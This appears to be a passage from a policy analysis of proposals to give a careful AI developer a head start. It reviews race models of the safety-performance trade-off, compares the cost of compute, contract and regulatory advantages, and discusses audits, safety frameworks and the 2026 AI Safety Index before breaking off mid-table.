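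This objection is weaker when luck affects who wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the model so that a higher score makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Public knowledge of capabilities was less risky in this model than each state knowing only its own, unless small leads in performance nearly decide the race. A visible head start that clearly separated two close competitors might therefore make the race safer.

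A smaller lead can also be enough if the developers have less to lose by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which every developer pledges to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose e is 0.8, the developers pledge half the prize, and they value donated money at 60 per cent of money they keep. By the paper's formula, the lead needed for full safety falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so a designer who could get developers to make this pledge could give a smaller head start.

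### Compute that can buy safety or performance

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as something a team simply has. In practice, developers buy much of it, and the same chips can run safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model around this choice, and of all these models it comes closest to the head-start policy. A designer sets the price of compute, either for all developers or for one. Each developer then decides how much to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety:

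performance: p = B·Xp^β

safety: s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

- Xp and Xs are the amounts of compute that the developer spends on performance and on safety.
- B and A measure how productive it is at each.
- β and α measure how quickly results improve with more compute. At 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result.
- θ (theta) measures the safety-performance trade-off. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on it. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

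The safety figure s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. The probability of avoiding one is s/(1 + s), so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance.

Developer i wins with probability q_i = p_i/Σp, which is its share of the total performance of all developers. This makes the race a kind of lottery contest. The developer's expected payoff is

u_i = σ_i·q_i − (1 − Σσ_j·q_j)·d_i − r·(Xs,i + Xp,i)

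Here σ_i (sigma) is the chance of avoiding disaster if developer i wins, and the prize is worth 1. The sum Σσ_j·q_j, taken over all possible winners, is the overall chance of avoiding disaster. Developer i loses d_i if there is a disaster, and pays r per unit of compute.

A developer therefore has two reasons to spend on safety, because a disaster would destroy the prize and reduce the developer's payoff by a further d. The payoff does not include harm to rivals or the public. The equations have no neat solution, so Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria by computer.

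### A higher price for everyone

If all developers are identical and pay the same price, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. This multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). Let α and β both be 0.5, and let the developer start with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0.5, doubling both raises that chance to about 91 per cent, because the extra safety work more than makes up for the extra performance. If θ is 2, the chance falls to 86 per cent, so more expensive compute helps because developers buy less of both.

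Jensen and colleagues had little evidence on the size of θ. They cited work in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but noted that there was far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. Without knowing θ, a designer cannot tell whether cheaper compute would make developers safer, even if all of them received it.

### A discount for one developer

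The most encouraging result for supporters of the policy comes from Jensen and colleagues. They found that a designer can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100 per cent as it likes by subsidising only one developer's compute heavily enough, provided that a disaster harms the developers (d > 0). The rivals become practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can shift its focus from performance to safety and achieve a high level of it.

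A smaller subsidy can do harm. Jensen and colleagues held one developer's price at 1 and gradually lowered the other's. Unless θ was low, the first reductions made a disaster more likely, and only much larger reductions reversed the effect. With a small discount, the favoured developer buys more performance, which makes its system harder to keep safe, while its rival is still close enough to compete. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, says that safety can be especially bad when one developer has only a small advantage, because those behind may find it worthwhile to catch up by trading safety for performance.

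Even half-price compute may be too small a subsidy to make the race safer. Jensen and colleagues used this discount to compare possible recipients, and in one comparison with a high θ, giving neither developer the discount was safer than giving it to one of them. This fits the lottery contest, in which halving one side's cost of effort barely discourages the other.

The equations also point to an exception, when θ is zero, that Jensen and colleagues do not include when they state the result for very large subsidies. If either developer can cause a disaster, avoiding one also depends on the rival becoming safe, even though its compute is no cheaper. When θ is above zero, the rival does become safe, because a rival with no hope of winning stops buying performance, and its weak system is easy to make safe. But when θ is zero, a weak system is no easier to make safe than a strong one. For example,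 if A is 10, α is 0.5, and the disaster cost and the rival's compute price are both 1, a rival that cannot win buys only enough safety for a 75 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The overall chance levels off at about the same figure, however cheap the favoured developer's compute becomes.

### Who can cause a disaster

The rival's behaviour matters much more if the rival can cause a disaster without winning. Jensen and colleagues considered both cases. If any developer can cause a disaster, the outcome is safe only if all of them avoid one, so the overall chance of safety is the product of their individual chances. If only the winner can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed, the overall chance is the average of those individual chances, weighted by how likely each developer is to win.

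A subsidy could make the favoured developer a little safer and more likely to win, but also lead its rival to cut corners on safety to keep up.

| Invented example | Before the subsidy | After the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured developer's chance of avoiding disaster | 90% | 95% |
| Rival's chance of avoiding disaster | 50% | 30% |
| Odds of winning, favoured developer to rival | 80:20 | 90:10 |
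| Overall safety if either can cause a disaster | 45% | 28.5% |
| Overall safety if only the winner can | 82% | 88.5% |

The same subsidy makes the world safer if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and much more dangerous if either developer can. In the first case, it would help even if the rival abandoned safety altogether, because the subsidised developer has a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 95 per cent chance of being safe, which together give an 85.5 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. In the second case, the subsidy does harm once the rival's chance of avoiding disaster falls below about 47 per cent, a drop of less than three percentage points.

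A designer may not know which case applies. With these numbers, it would weigh a gain of 6.5 points against a loss of 16.5, so it should refuse the subsidy if it thinks there is more than a 28 per cent chance that either developer could cause a disaster.

The assumption that only the winner matters is reasonable when the danger comes from one decisive system, such as the first superintelligence, but not when systems can do great harm during training or ordinary use, before anyone has won. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a catastrophe at any leading developer destroys what every developer hoped to gain. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. Supporters of a head start therefore need reason to think that a developer that falls behind can no longer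 do much damage.

### Helping the stronger developer

Developers also differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers that were identical except that one had a higher B. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the stronger developer is the better recipient of the subsidy whenever θ is above −1, which excludes only cases where better performance makes safety much easier. If either can cause a disaster, the stronger developer is the better recipient when θ is high enough, and the weaker one when θ is low.

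When the trade-off is steep, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety. Helping the stronger one widens its lead and relieves some of the pressure on it, while helping the weaker one narrows the gap and gives both a reason to cut corners. When the trade-off is mild, both are willing to invest in safety anyway, and a wider gap does more harm than good because it pushes the weaker developer into taking risks.

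Subsidising the better recipient may still be less safe than subsidising nobody. In one comparison, the stronger developer was twice as productive and a subsidy halved the recipient's compute price. Subsidising only the stronger developer was the safest policy when θ was fairly high, but subsidising nobody was safest when θ was higher still. A moderate subsidy is least likely to help when the trade-off is steep, yet a steep trade-off is the usual reason for worrying about a race.

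### Helping the more careful developer

Supporters of the head-start policy want to help the most careful developer, which may not be the strongest. Whether subsidizing that developer makes the race safer depends partly on what "careful" means. Jensen and colleagues first take it to mean believing that safety is hard to achieve. In the model, a careful developer thinks A is low, while a less careful one thinks A is high, so that a little safety work achieves a lot.

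In the example, the true value of A was 10. One developer knew this, and the other believed it was higher. If the mistake was large enough, subsidizing the well-informed developer was always safer than giving its rival the same subsidy. If the mistake was moderate, subsidizing the mistaken developer was sometimes safer. The result for large mistakes also requires that only the winner can cause a disaster. When either developer can, even a huge difference in beliefs does not guarantee that subsidizing the well-informed one is safer.

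This result is weaker support for the policy than it may seem, because it compares subsidizing one developer with subsidizing the other, and a designer can also subsidize neither. It also applies most clearly to a rival that thinks safety is trivially easy. If the leading companies all say that safety is difficult and differ only on how difficult, a designer can't use the model to decide which of them to help.

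In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues instead define the careful developer as the one that would suffer more from a disaster (a higher d). Under this definition, helping the less careful developer can be safer. Because it has little to lose, the less careful developer responds to competition by cutting safety. Helping its careful rival therefore makes it more reckless, and the rival may be unable to make up for this. If the designer helps the less careful developer instead, that developer is under less pressure and can put more effort into safety. The careful developer falls behind but fears a disaster too much to cut safety by much.

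In one of the paper's examples, a disaster cost one developer twice as much as the other, and subsidising the less careful developer was safer at every value of θ. When safety work was made ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidising the careful developer was safer if θ was high enough. The appendix gives no simple rule for which developer to subsidise. If either developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the careful one is less safe. At higher values of θ, the answer depends on the other parameters, including the price of compute.

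A policy of giving public money to the company least worried about disaster would be hard to defend. It would also reward companies for seeming reckless, an effect the model leaves out because it treats each developer's attitude as fixed. The appendix is more useful as a warning about how rivals might react. Before helping a careful company, a policy designer should ask which competitors would respond by taking more risk, and how much more.

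Jensen and colleagues note that every developer in the model wants to win and values safety only as a way to protect its gains. A developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. It is hard to say how close any real company comes to being like that, since even one founded to promote safety needs revenue to stay in the race.

### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues tested each claim numerically instead of proving it. They solved the model at a finite set of parameter values, concentrating on those they thought most likely, and checked that the claim held at each. They describe the results as robust observations about the model's behaviour, but there could be exceptions between or beyond the values they tested, like the one that arises when θ is zero.

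Developers in the model also cannot enter or leave the race. This may make the policy look worse than it is, since it is partly meant to make rivals give up. Suppose, in the invented example, that a rival can no longer cause a disaster once it drops out. Overall safety is then 95 per cent if the rival leaves and 28.5 per cent if it stays and cuts corners. A one-in-four chance that it leaves would make the subsidy worthwhile, even if either developer can cause a disaster while still in the race.

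A rival might also leave the race as part of a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study pacts in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leading are high, it works only for certain gaps between the two. According to Jensen and colleagues' description of the result, the leader and laggard must not be too close.

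The model assumes that performance has no value apart from winning, which makes the policy look better than it is. Under this assumption, a developer that is certain to win has no use for more performance, so it can put its cheap compute into safety. Real developers also make money from performance, and some want powerful AI sooner for its own sake, so a favoured developer with no serious rivals might still prefer a better product to a safer one. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result for very large subsidies would not strictly hold if performance had value of its own.

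But customers may also want safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which companies build products on someone else's AI model and bear the costs when it proves unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, so its provider has a commercial reason to invest in safety. In this market, competition among the companies building products generally increases safety investment. This would soften the conflict between safety and profit for harms that customers notice and pay for, but less so for a disaster that mostly hurts other people.

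Jensen and colleagues also leave out the compute that serves customers, which Gan (2026) includes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A developer can then do more safety research by serving its customers less, without delaying its next model. In his illustrative scenario, moving compute from customers to safety, especially early on, reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If something like this is possible, a careful developer can do some of its safety work without a lead, but it needs money to replace the lost revenue. A designer could supply that money without trying to discourage anyone.

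Jensen's summary concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that it would probably be much better to give discounts to developers that pass a safety audit. The recipient of an unconditional discount can spend all of the cheap compute on performance. An audit would address that one weakness, but it would not stop an unsubsidised rival from cutting corners unless the rival could earn the discount too.

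### Races in which developers can respond

In Jensen and colleagues' model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', developers choose once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that developers in such a static race do not face the problems of observing rivals and coordinating over time. Models with many periods show more of what happens after a developer gains a lead.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, studies states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to use it safely. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a close race. If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it is willing to risk using the technology, and the danger falls if it catches up. A head start that turned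 a close race between bitter rivals into a moderate gap could therefore increase the danger.

The effect of a lead depends on more than its size. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a constant rate that neither controls. The risk of disaster grows as the more advanced firm gets further beyond the safe level. In a pattern they call pacing, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond that level, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival, which keeps racing, catches up.

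The leader uses its lead to be cautious here, as supporters of a head start hope, but its rival never becomes discouraged. The leader may lose its advantage by waiting, and a designer who wanted it to wait again would have to give it another lead. Fudenberg and Koh also find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria when the risk is intermediate, and only pacing is an equilibrium when the risk is high. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

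Caution by one developer may also achieve less than a rule for all of them. In Gan's competition scenario, three equal developers race and take 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. When only one developer slows to that pace, the others slow down by less, and the risk falls much less. These figures depend heavily on inputs that Gan assumed or took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are not forecasts. The comparison is still relevant to a head start, because a favoured developer that used its lead to slow down would be acting without a common rule.

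Gan's formulas also give a rough idea of how long a lead would have to be. With his numbers, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with one third if all three are level. A one-month lead, which is closer to the gaps some writers describe among American companies, would raise the chance only to about 35 per cent.

Gan does not study subsidies, but his payoff formula can be used to calculate how much a developer gains by speeding up. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth three times what each has anyway, as in his baseline. In a level race, finishing a month earlier improves each developer's prospects by about 2.25 per cent. If one is nine months ahead, this gain falls to 1.7 per cent for the leader but rises to 2.5 per cent for the follower, which has more of the prize left to win. The follower gains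 less than in a level race only when the gap exceeds about 18 months. The calculation covers only the competition for the prize and leaves out how each developer would adjust to the other. But it suggests that a lead would have to be about as long as the whole race to weaken the follower's incentive to speed up.

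## Compute, contracts and regulation as ways to give the advantage

To give the favoured developer a lead as long as a whole race, the designer can supply it with compute, buy its products, or change the rules so that they weigh less on it than on its rivals. The costs of these instruments differ by several orders of magnitude, and so does the share of the benefit that the favoured developer keeps.

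### What a year's lead would cost in compute

A rough price for a one-year lead makes the instruments easier to compare. Suppose that:

- each leading developer does its training and research on the equivalent of one million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip
- an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs all year, which comes to about $21,900 per chip and $22 billion per developer
- each developer's compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of what the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 for the largest training runs
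- extra chips are as productive as the first ones, and rivals do not react.

The first assumption is only a guess at the order of magnitude, and the cost rises or falls in proportion to it.

A developer is a year ahead in compute if it has today what its rivals will have in a year. It would need four million chips, and the extra three million would cost about $66 billion for the year. But by then rivals will also have better algorithms. If better algorithms make each chip three times as useful every year, and everyone discovers them at the same time, the favoured developer needs 12 times its rivals' compute, and the extra chips would cost about $240 billion.

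The lead also has to be renewed in the second year, when the rivals have four million chips each and the favoured developer needs 16 million even on the cheaper estimate. If the price of computing had fallen by 30 per cent, the extra 12 million would cost about $184 billion. A one-month lead is far cheaper, at $2.7 billion to $5 billion for the first year.

After their first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The lower estimate of the cost of a one-year lead is about 9 per cent of that, or roughly 1 per cent of what the US federal government spends in a year. A determined government could afford it, but no government now gives an AI developer support worth close to that much.

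### Public supercomputers

The simplest way to give a favoured developer compute is to let it use a machine the state already owns, but today's programmes are meant for other users. The main one in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from a federal supercomputing centre, lists universities, non-profits, public agencies, and startups and small businesses with federal grants as eligible. A large AI company would not normally qualify. Anthropic and OpenAI take part in the programme as suppliers of access to their models.

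The amounts of compute are also small. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the federally supported machines, which together have about 1,360 H100-class chips. Renting them all at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost about $30 million a year. Researchers share the machines and must finish their work within 12 months. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

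Recipients must also make their research products openly available. This is sensible for publicly funded work and good for safety research that every developer ought to use, but it defeats the purpose of a head start because rivals can read the results.

A separate NSF programme, ACCESS, accepts applications from researchers at American companies, and small businesses with strong research departments have the best chance. NSF is also starting a $100 million programme for up to ten regional computing hubs to serve researchers, students and educators. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, does not expect the agency to keep up with the largest private machines. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, she says NSF "will be priced out" at the very highest end and aims to provide the next level down.

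Europe's public machines are larger but serve a similar group. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It is the largest part of the UK's AI Research Resource, which mainly serves researchers and some smaller companies. In the EU, startups and small companies can apply for free time on the AI Factories, a network built around public supercomputers. One 2025 route offered up to 50,000 chip-hours, worth about $125,000 at the price assumed here, and another offered more to larger projects. All of Isambard-AI would add only about half a per cent to the compute of the hypothetical developer with a million H100s.

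A government could change the eligibility rules. A fixed allotment of free compute would then be a head start in the strict sense, but it would have the same weakness as in the lottery contest. A developer that already buys $22 billion of compute can accept $200 million worth from the state and buy $200 million less, leaving its rivals facing the same competitor as before. A percentage discount on every chip is harder to offset in this way.

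### Scarce chips, power and land

When chips are scarce, priority access to them can be worth more than money. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out" and that the company's installed chips were fully in use. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing a Politico report, noted that large computing providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI laboratories. The market therefore already favours some developers based on their size rather than their caution.

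The Defense Production Act lets the US government require suppliers to fill orders it judges necessary for national defence before their other orders. If the government used this power to get chips to a favoured developer sooner, the developer would still pay for them, so the cost to the Treasury would be small, but rivals would lose as much access to chips as the developer gained.

Suppose four equal developers share four million chips and nobody can get more. Moving about 1.3 million of them to one developer would leave it with 2.3 million and each rival with about 570,000, a ratio of four to one, as in the $66 billion example. Roughly seven months of the resulting lead would come from the favoured developer's gain and five from its rivals' loss.

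In both models, taking chips from rivals also leads to less racing than a subsidy does. In the lottery contest, doubling the rival's cost gives the favoured developer the same chance of winning as halving its own, but total effort is 0.333 instead of 0.667. In the all-pay auction, total effort is 0.375 instead of 0.75. In theory, a designer who wants less racing should therefore prefer taking chips from rivals to subsidising the favoured developer.

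In practice, rationing would affect rivals unevenly. It would cover new deliveries but not chips already installed, although with compute growing fourfold a year, three quarters of next year's compute has yet to be delivered. An order addressed to Nvidia would not affect a rival that designs its own chips, as Google does, or a foreign developer with its own supply. It would most affect rivals that rent all their compute, which are not necessarily the ones that are careless about safety.

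A government can also offer power and land. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres and power plants. Cheap electricity alone would help little. If an H100 and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for about 10 cents of the $2.50 hourly price, so even free power would cut the price by only 4 per cent. Getting power sooner would help more, because a developer that connects to the grid a year earlier can use its chips a year earlier. But the tenant of a federal site may be a cloud company that rents capacity to several developers, and rivals would then share the advantage unless the lease forbade it.

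Private owners of chips can give a developer discounts or priority without a change in the law. Their recent public gifts have mostly gone to science. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised NAIRR one million H100-hours (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, 2025). National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from several providers, plans to give the White House $100 million in computing credits for a federal science programme. NVIDIA (2026) announced commitments worth $1 billion over five years to universities, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government.

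A chip maker has a commercial reason to help many developers, since it would rather not depend on one customer. Anjney Midha, a co-founder of National Compute, told Politico that there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. A cloud company that owns part of a developer has a commercial reason to favor that developer. It may already be giving its partner a discount for reasons unrelated to safety, and competing cloud companies can do the same for their own partners.

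### Contracts

A government can also help by buying from the developer. It can award a contract without competition, which gives the developer revenue and can help it raise more money. Or it can promise to buy a future product that meets a stated standard. The developer isn't paid until it delivers, but it may be able to borrow against the promise. Classified work brings other benefits, such as staff with security clearances and knowledge of what the government wants next.

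The best-documented examples are the contracts that the US Department of Defense signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Each agreement allowed the department to pay up to $200 million but did not guarantee that amount. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and all four agreements provided for the company and the Pentagon to exchange information.

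The awards gave none of the four competitors an advantage over the other three, because all four received the same ceiling. They may have given all four an advantage over smaller developers. The stated purpose was military usefulness, so the awards indicate how large such contracts can be, but they aren't a precedent for rewarding caution.

The contracts are small compared with private spending. One $200 million ceiling is about 0.03 per cent of the $725 billion, and all four together come to 0.11 per cent. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts, but from a low base compared with the industry's own budgets. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Even if one AI developer had received all of that, it would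 have covered only about a fifth of the lower cost estimate for a one-year lead.

Using the assumptions above, the table converts several sums into chips and time, as if one leading developer had received each sum in full. A 1 per cent increase in compute corresponds to about two and a half days of growth.

| Support | Value | H100s for a year | Lead it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR | $2.5 million | 114 | under an hour |
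| All of NAIRR's H100-class chips | $30 million a year | 1,360 | about 9 hours |
| National Compute's planned credits | $100 million | 4,600 | just over a day |
| One Pentagon award at its ceiling | $200 million | 9,100 | 2.4 days |
| Three million extra chips | $66 billion a year | 3 million | one year |

Money could matter more to a developer that could not otherwise raise it. But if $200 million would make a decisive difference to a developer, that developer is probably too far behind for the money to put it in the lead.

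Unlike a gift of compute, a contract also shows every developer that the government is willing to buy, so it can enlarge the prize as well as the favoured developer's budget. The Pentagon's prototypes became the basis of AI tools on its classified networks, so a company that wins a modest first contract can hope for larger ones. If rivals can compete for those later contracts, they have more reason to stay in the race.

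The all-pay auction illustrates how small an increase in the prize can undo the policy. With a prize of V and a head start of h, the rival's average effort is (V² − h²)/(2V). When the prize is worth 1, a head start of 0.5 reduces that effort from 0.5 to 0.375. If follow-on business raises the prize to 1.21, effort returns to about 0.5, and at 1.5 it reaches 0.67. So if the contract raises the value of winning by more than about 21 per cent, the rival tries harder than if the government had done nothing.

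The designer can prevent this by reserving the later contracts for the favoured developer, but the state then depends on one supplier. Alternatively, the designer can open the contracts to any developer that meets a demanding safety standard. Rivals would still compete, and if the standard measured the right things, some of their effort would go into safety.

### Approval, exemptions and the cost of compliance

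Favourable regulation may be the cheapest way to give the advantage. Suppose a government required developers to get its approval before releasing a powerful model, and approved the favoured company's models three months sooner than anyone else's. Buying a three-month lead with compute would cost about $9 billion to $19 billion on the assumptions above, whereas a faster decision would cost the government almost nothing.

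Faster approval gives the favoured developer a three-month lead in the market but may give it no lead in capability, because rivals can continue to train and improve their models while they wait. To slow rivals' research, the rule would have to apply to training or to the use of models inside the company. Other things being equal, a faster review is also less thorough, so a policy designer who speeds up approval of a careful company's models is relying on its reputation at the point where a test would be most informative.

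An exemption from competition law would let developers share safety results, pool compute or agree to delay a release without fear of an antitrust case. This is the least useful measure for favouring one company, because any agreement would involve at least one other developer. An exemption that let the favoured developer buy its rivals would create a lead quickly, but by removing competitors rather than discouraging them.

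Rules can favour some developers even when they apply to all. An audit costing $20 million a year would take less than 0.1 per cent of a $22 billion compute budget, but a fifth of a $100 million one. Large companies could easily pay this, while small ones might leave the market. That would reduce the number of competitors, but it would protect rich developers whether or not they are careful.

Purchasing rules can have a similar effect. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, proposed contract terms for AI suppliers that would also bind the developers of the underlying models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's objection that publishers of open models, which anyone can download and run, could not comply and would lose access to federal contracts. Nvidia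 benefits from open models because they create more customers for its chips, but the mechanism it described is plausible, because a publisher that never deals with the government cannot easily make commitments to it.

Other federal rules are easier on open models. White House officials said in August that the government would review closed models for security risks but, for now, not open ones. An open developer could therefore avoid a safety review and also lose a federal customer, however carefully it had built its model.

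### Audits and liability in California

Protecting developers from lawsuits if they pass an audit looks like the most promising regulatory advantage, because they would have to earn it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a state bill that, in its March 2025 version, would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by AI models that a state-designated private body had certified. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May the bill had replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could have sued, but would have had to overcome that presumption.

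The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, includes neither protection. A developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. No developer has to undergo an audit or hire an independent verification organisation, the law's name for an auditor with proven expertise in AI risk. By January 2028 a state agency must set out how it will designate these organisations and when it will withdraw the designation. The organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result.

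A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on a client in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

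California has therefore set up part of a system for identifying careful developers, but it offers them little reward. A good audit gives a developer some evidence for a future trial and perhaps a better reputation. The state must also publish a disclaimer that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Someone designing a head start could later make the same audits a condition for compute or contracts, which would be a step towards the audited discounts that Jensen preferred to unconditional ones.

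The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) noted that Anthropic had moved from advocating a gradual trial of outside testing in 2024 to calling for mandatory tests in June 2026. Such a rule would cost least for companies that already paid for outside tests. These companies might support it on its merits or out of self-interest, and we can't tell which from the text of a proposal.

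There is also an argument against the immunity that California dropped. The risk of being sued is part of a developer's loss from a disaster, which Jensen and colleagues call d in their model. Immunity reduces that loss for the company that the designer wants to be careful. It is also worth most to the company most exposed to lawsuits, which may be the one with the most dangerous products. For the company to be more careful overall, an audit would have to add more caution than the immunity removed.

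### Why a grant for safety also pays for capability

A grant restricted to safety work can still speed up the race, because the developer can use it to replace its own safety spending. Suppose a developer spends $22 billion a year on compute, 5 per cent of which, or $1.1 billion, goes to safety research. If it receives a $200 million safety grant and spends it all as promised, it can cut its own safety spending to $900 million and use the $200 million it saves to train a more capable model. An auditor who traced the grant would find nothing wrong, since all of it went to safety work.

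Most companies would probably not divert the whole sum. If this one normally put 5 cents of each additional dollar into safety, the grant would add $10 million to safety work and $190 million to capability. Only a grant larger than the $1.1 billion the company would have spent anyway would force it to do more safety research than it wanted. Below that size, a safety grant is close to an ordinary subsidy, and small subsidies can make the race more dangerous.

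Paying in compute instead of cash does not solve the problem. National Compute's credits cannot be exchanged for money, but a company that used such credits for safety research would free an equal amount of its own compute for other work. The designer could require the company to keep its safety spending at the previous level, which works for a year or two if the accounts are reliable. After that, nobody knows what the company would have spent without the grant, and a company that expects a grant has a reason to plan less safety spending of its own.

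A discount that applies only to safety compute is better designed. If the state pays half the price of every chip used for safety, each extra hour of safety research becomes cheaper relative to an hour of capability research, which encourages the company to do more of it. The state then has to decide which work counts as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both less likely to do harm and easier to sell, and the discount would give the company a strong incentive to classify such work as safety research.

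## Choosing the developer and holding it to its promises

A company that can relabel commercial work as safety research can also present itself as more careful than it is. If the designer offers a prize to whichever developer looks careful, even developers that would drop their precautions after winning have a reason to look careful. The designer therefore needs signals that a careless developer would not find worth copying.

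### Why a bigger gift needs a costlier signal

Suppose the designer offers an advantage worth $5 billion, and two developers want it, one careful and one careless. A good written safety policy costs each of them $10 million, so both produce one and the designer can't tell them apart. Holding back a model for three months of outside testing costs the careful developer $3 billion and the careless one $6 billion. The careful developer's cost is lower because it already has most of the safeguards that the testers look for. It gains $2 billion by submitting to the tests, while the careless developer would lose $1 billion and so does not apply.

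The tests separate the two developers only while the prize is worth between $3 billion and $6 billion, which is roughly what a one-month lead in compute would cost at the prices assumed earlier. A one-year lead would cost at least $66 billion, and if it were worth anything near that to the recipient, the careless developer would go through the tests too. Yet in most models of safety in a race, only a large advantage reliably reduces the danger. An advantage of that size would probably also give a careless developer enough reason to fake caution.

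A costly signal can also cancel the advantage it earns. If the careful developer was one month ahead, a three-month delay leaves it two months behind, and helping a developer that is behind can intensify the race. Conduct from before the designer announced the prize is easier to trust, because the developer was not trying to win it. But this evidence goes out of date quickly, since a company's leaders, owners and finances can change within a year. Even correctly identifying the more careful developer does not settle which one to help, because Jensen and colleagues found cases in which favouring the less cautious developer was safer.

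### Published safety frameworks

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will then apply. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such documents by law. A dozen companies now have a framework, some of them because they must, so having one cannot show which company is the most careful.

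The details could be more revealing. Outsiders can catch a developer breaking a numerical limit much more easily than breaking a promise to act responsibly, so publishing a number is riskier for the developer. The most systematic comparison of developers' practices shows that few have been eager to publish such limits.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index grades nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June from published documents, research papers, test results and a questionnaire to the companies. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave each company a grade from A to F in each domain, using absolute standards and their own weights. The institute then averaged the results, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

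Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives their grades as C+, C and C. The index's panel made mixed comments on four of the five American companies.

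| Developer | Overall result | What the panel credited | What the panel asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
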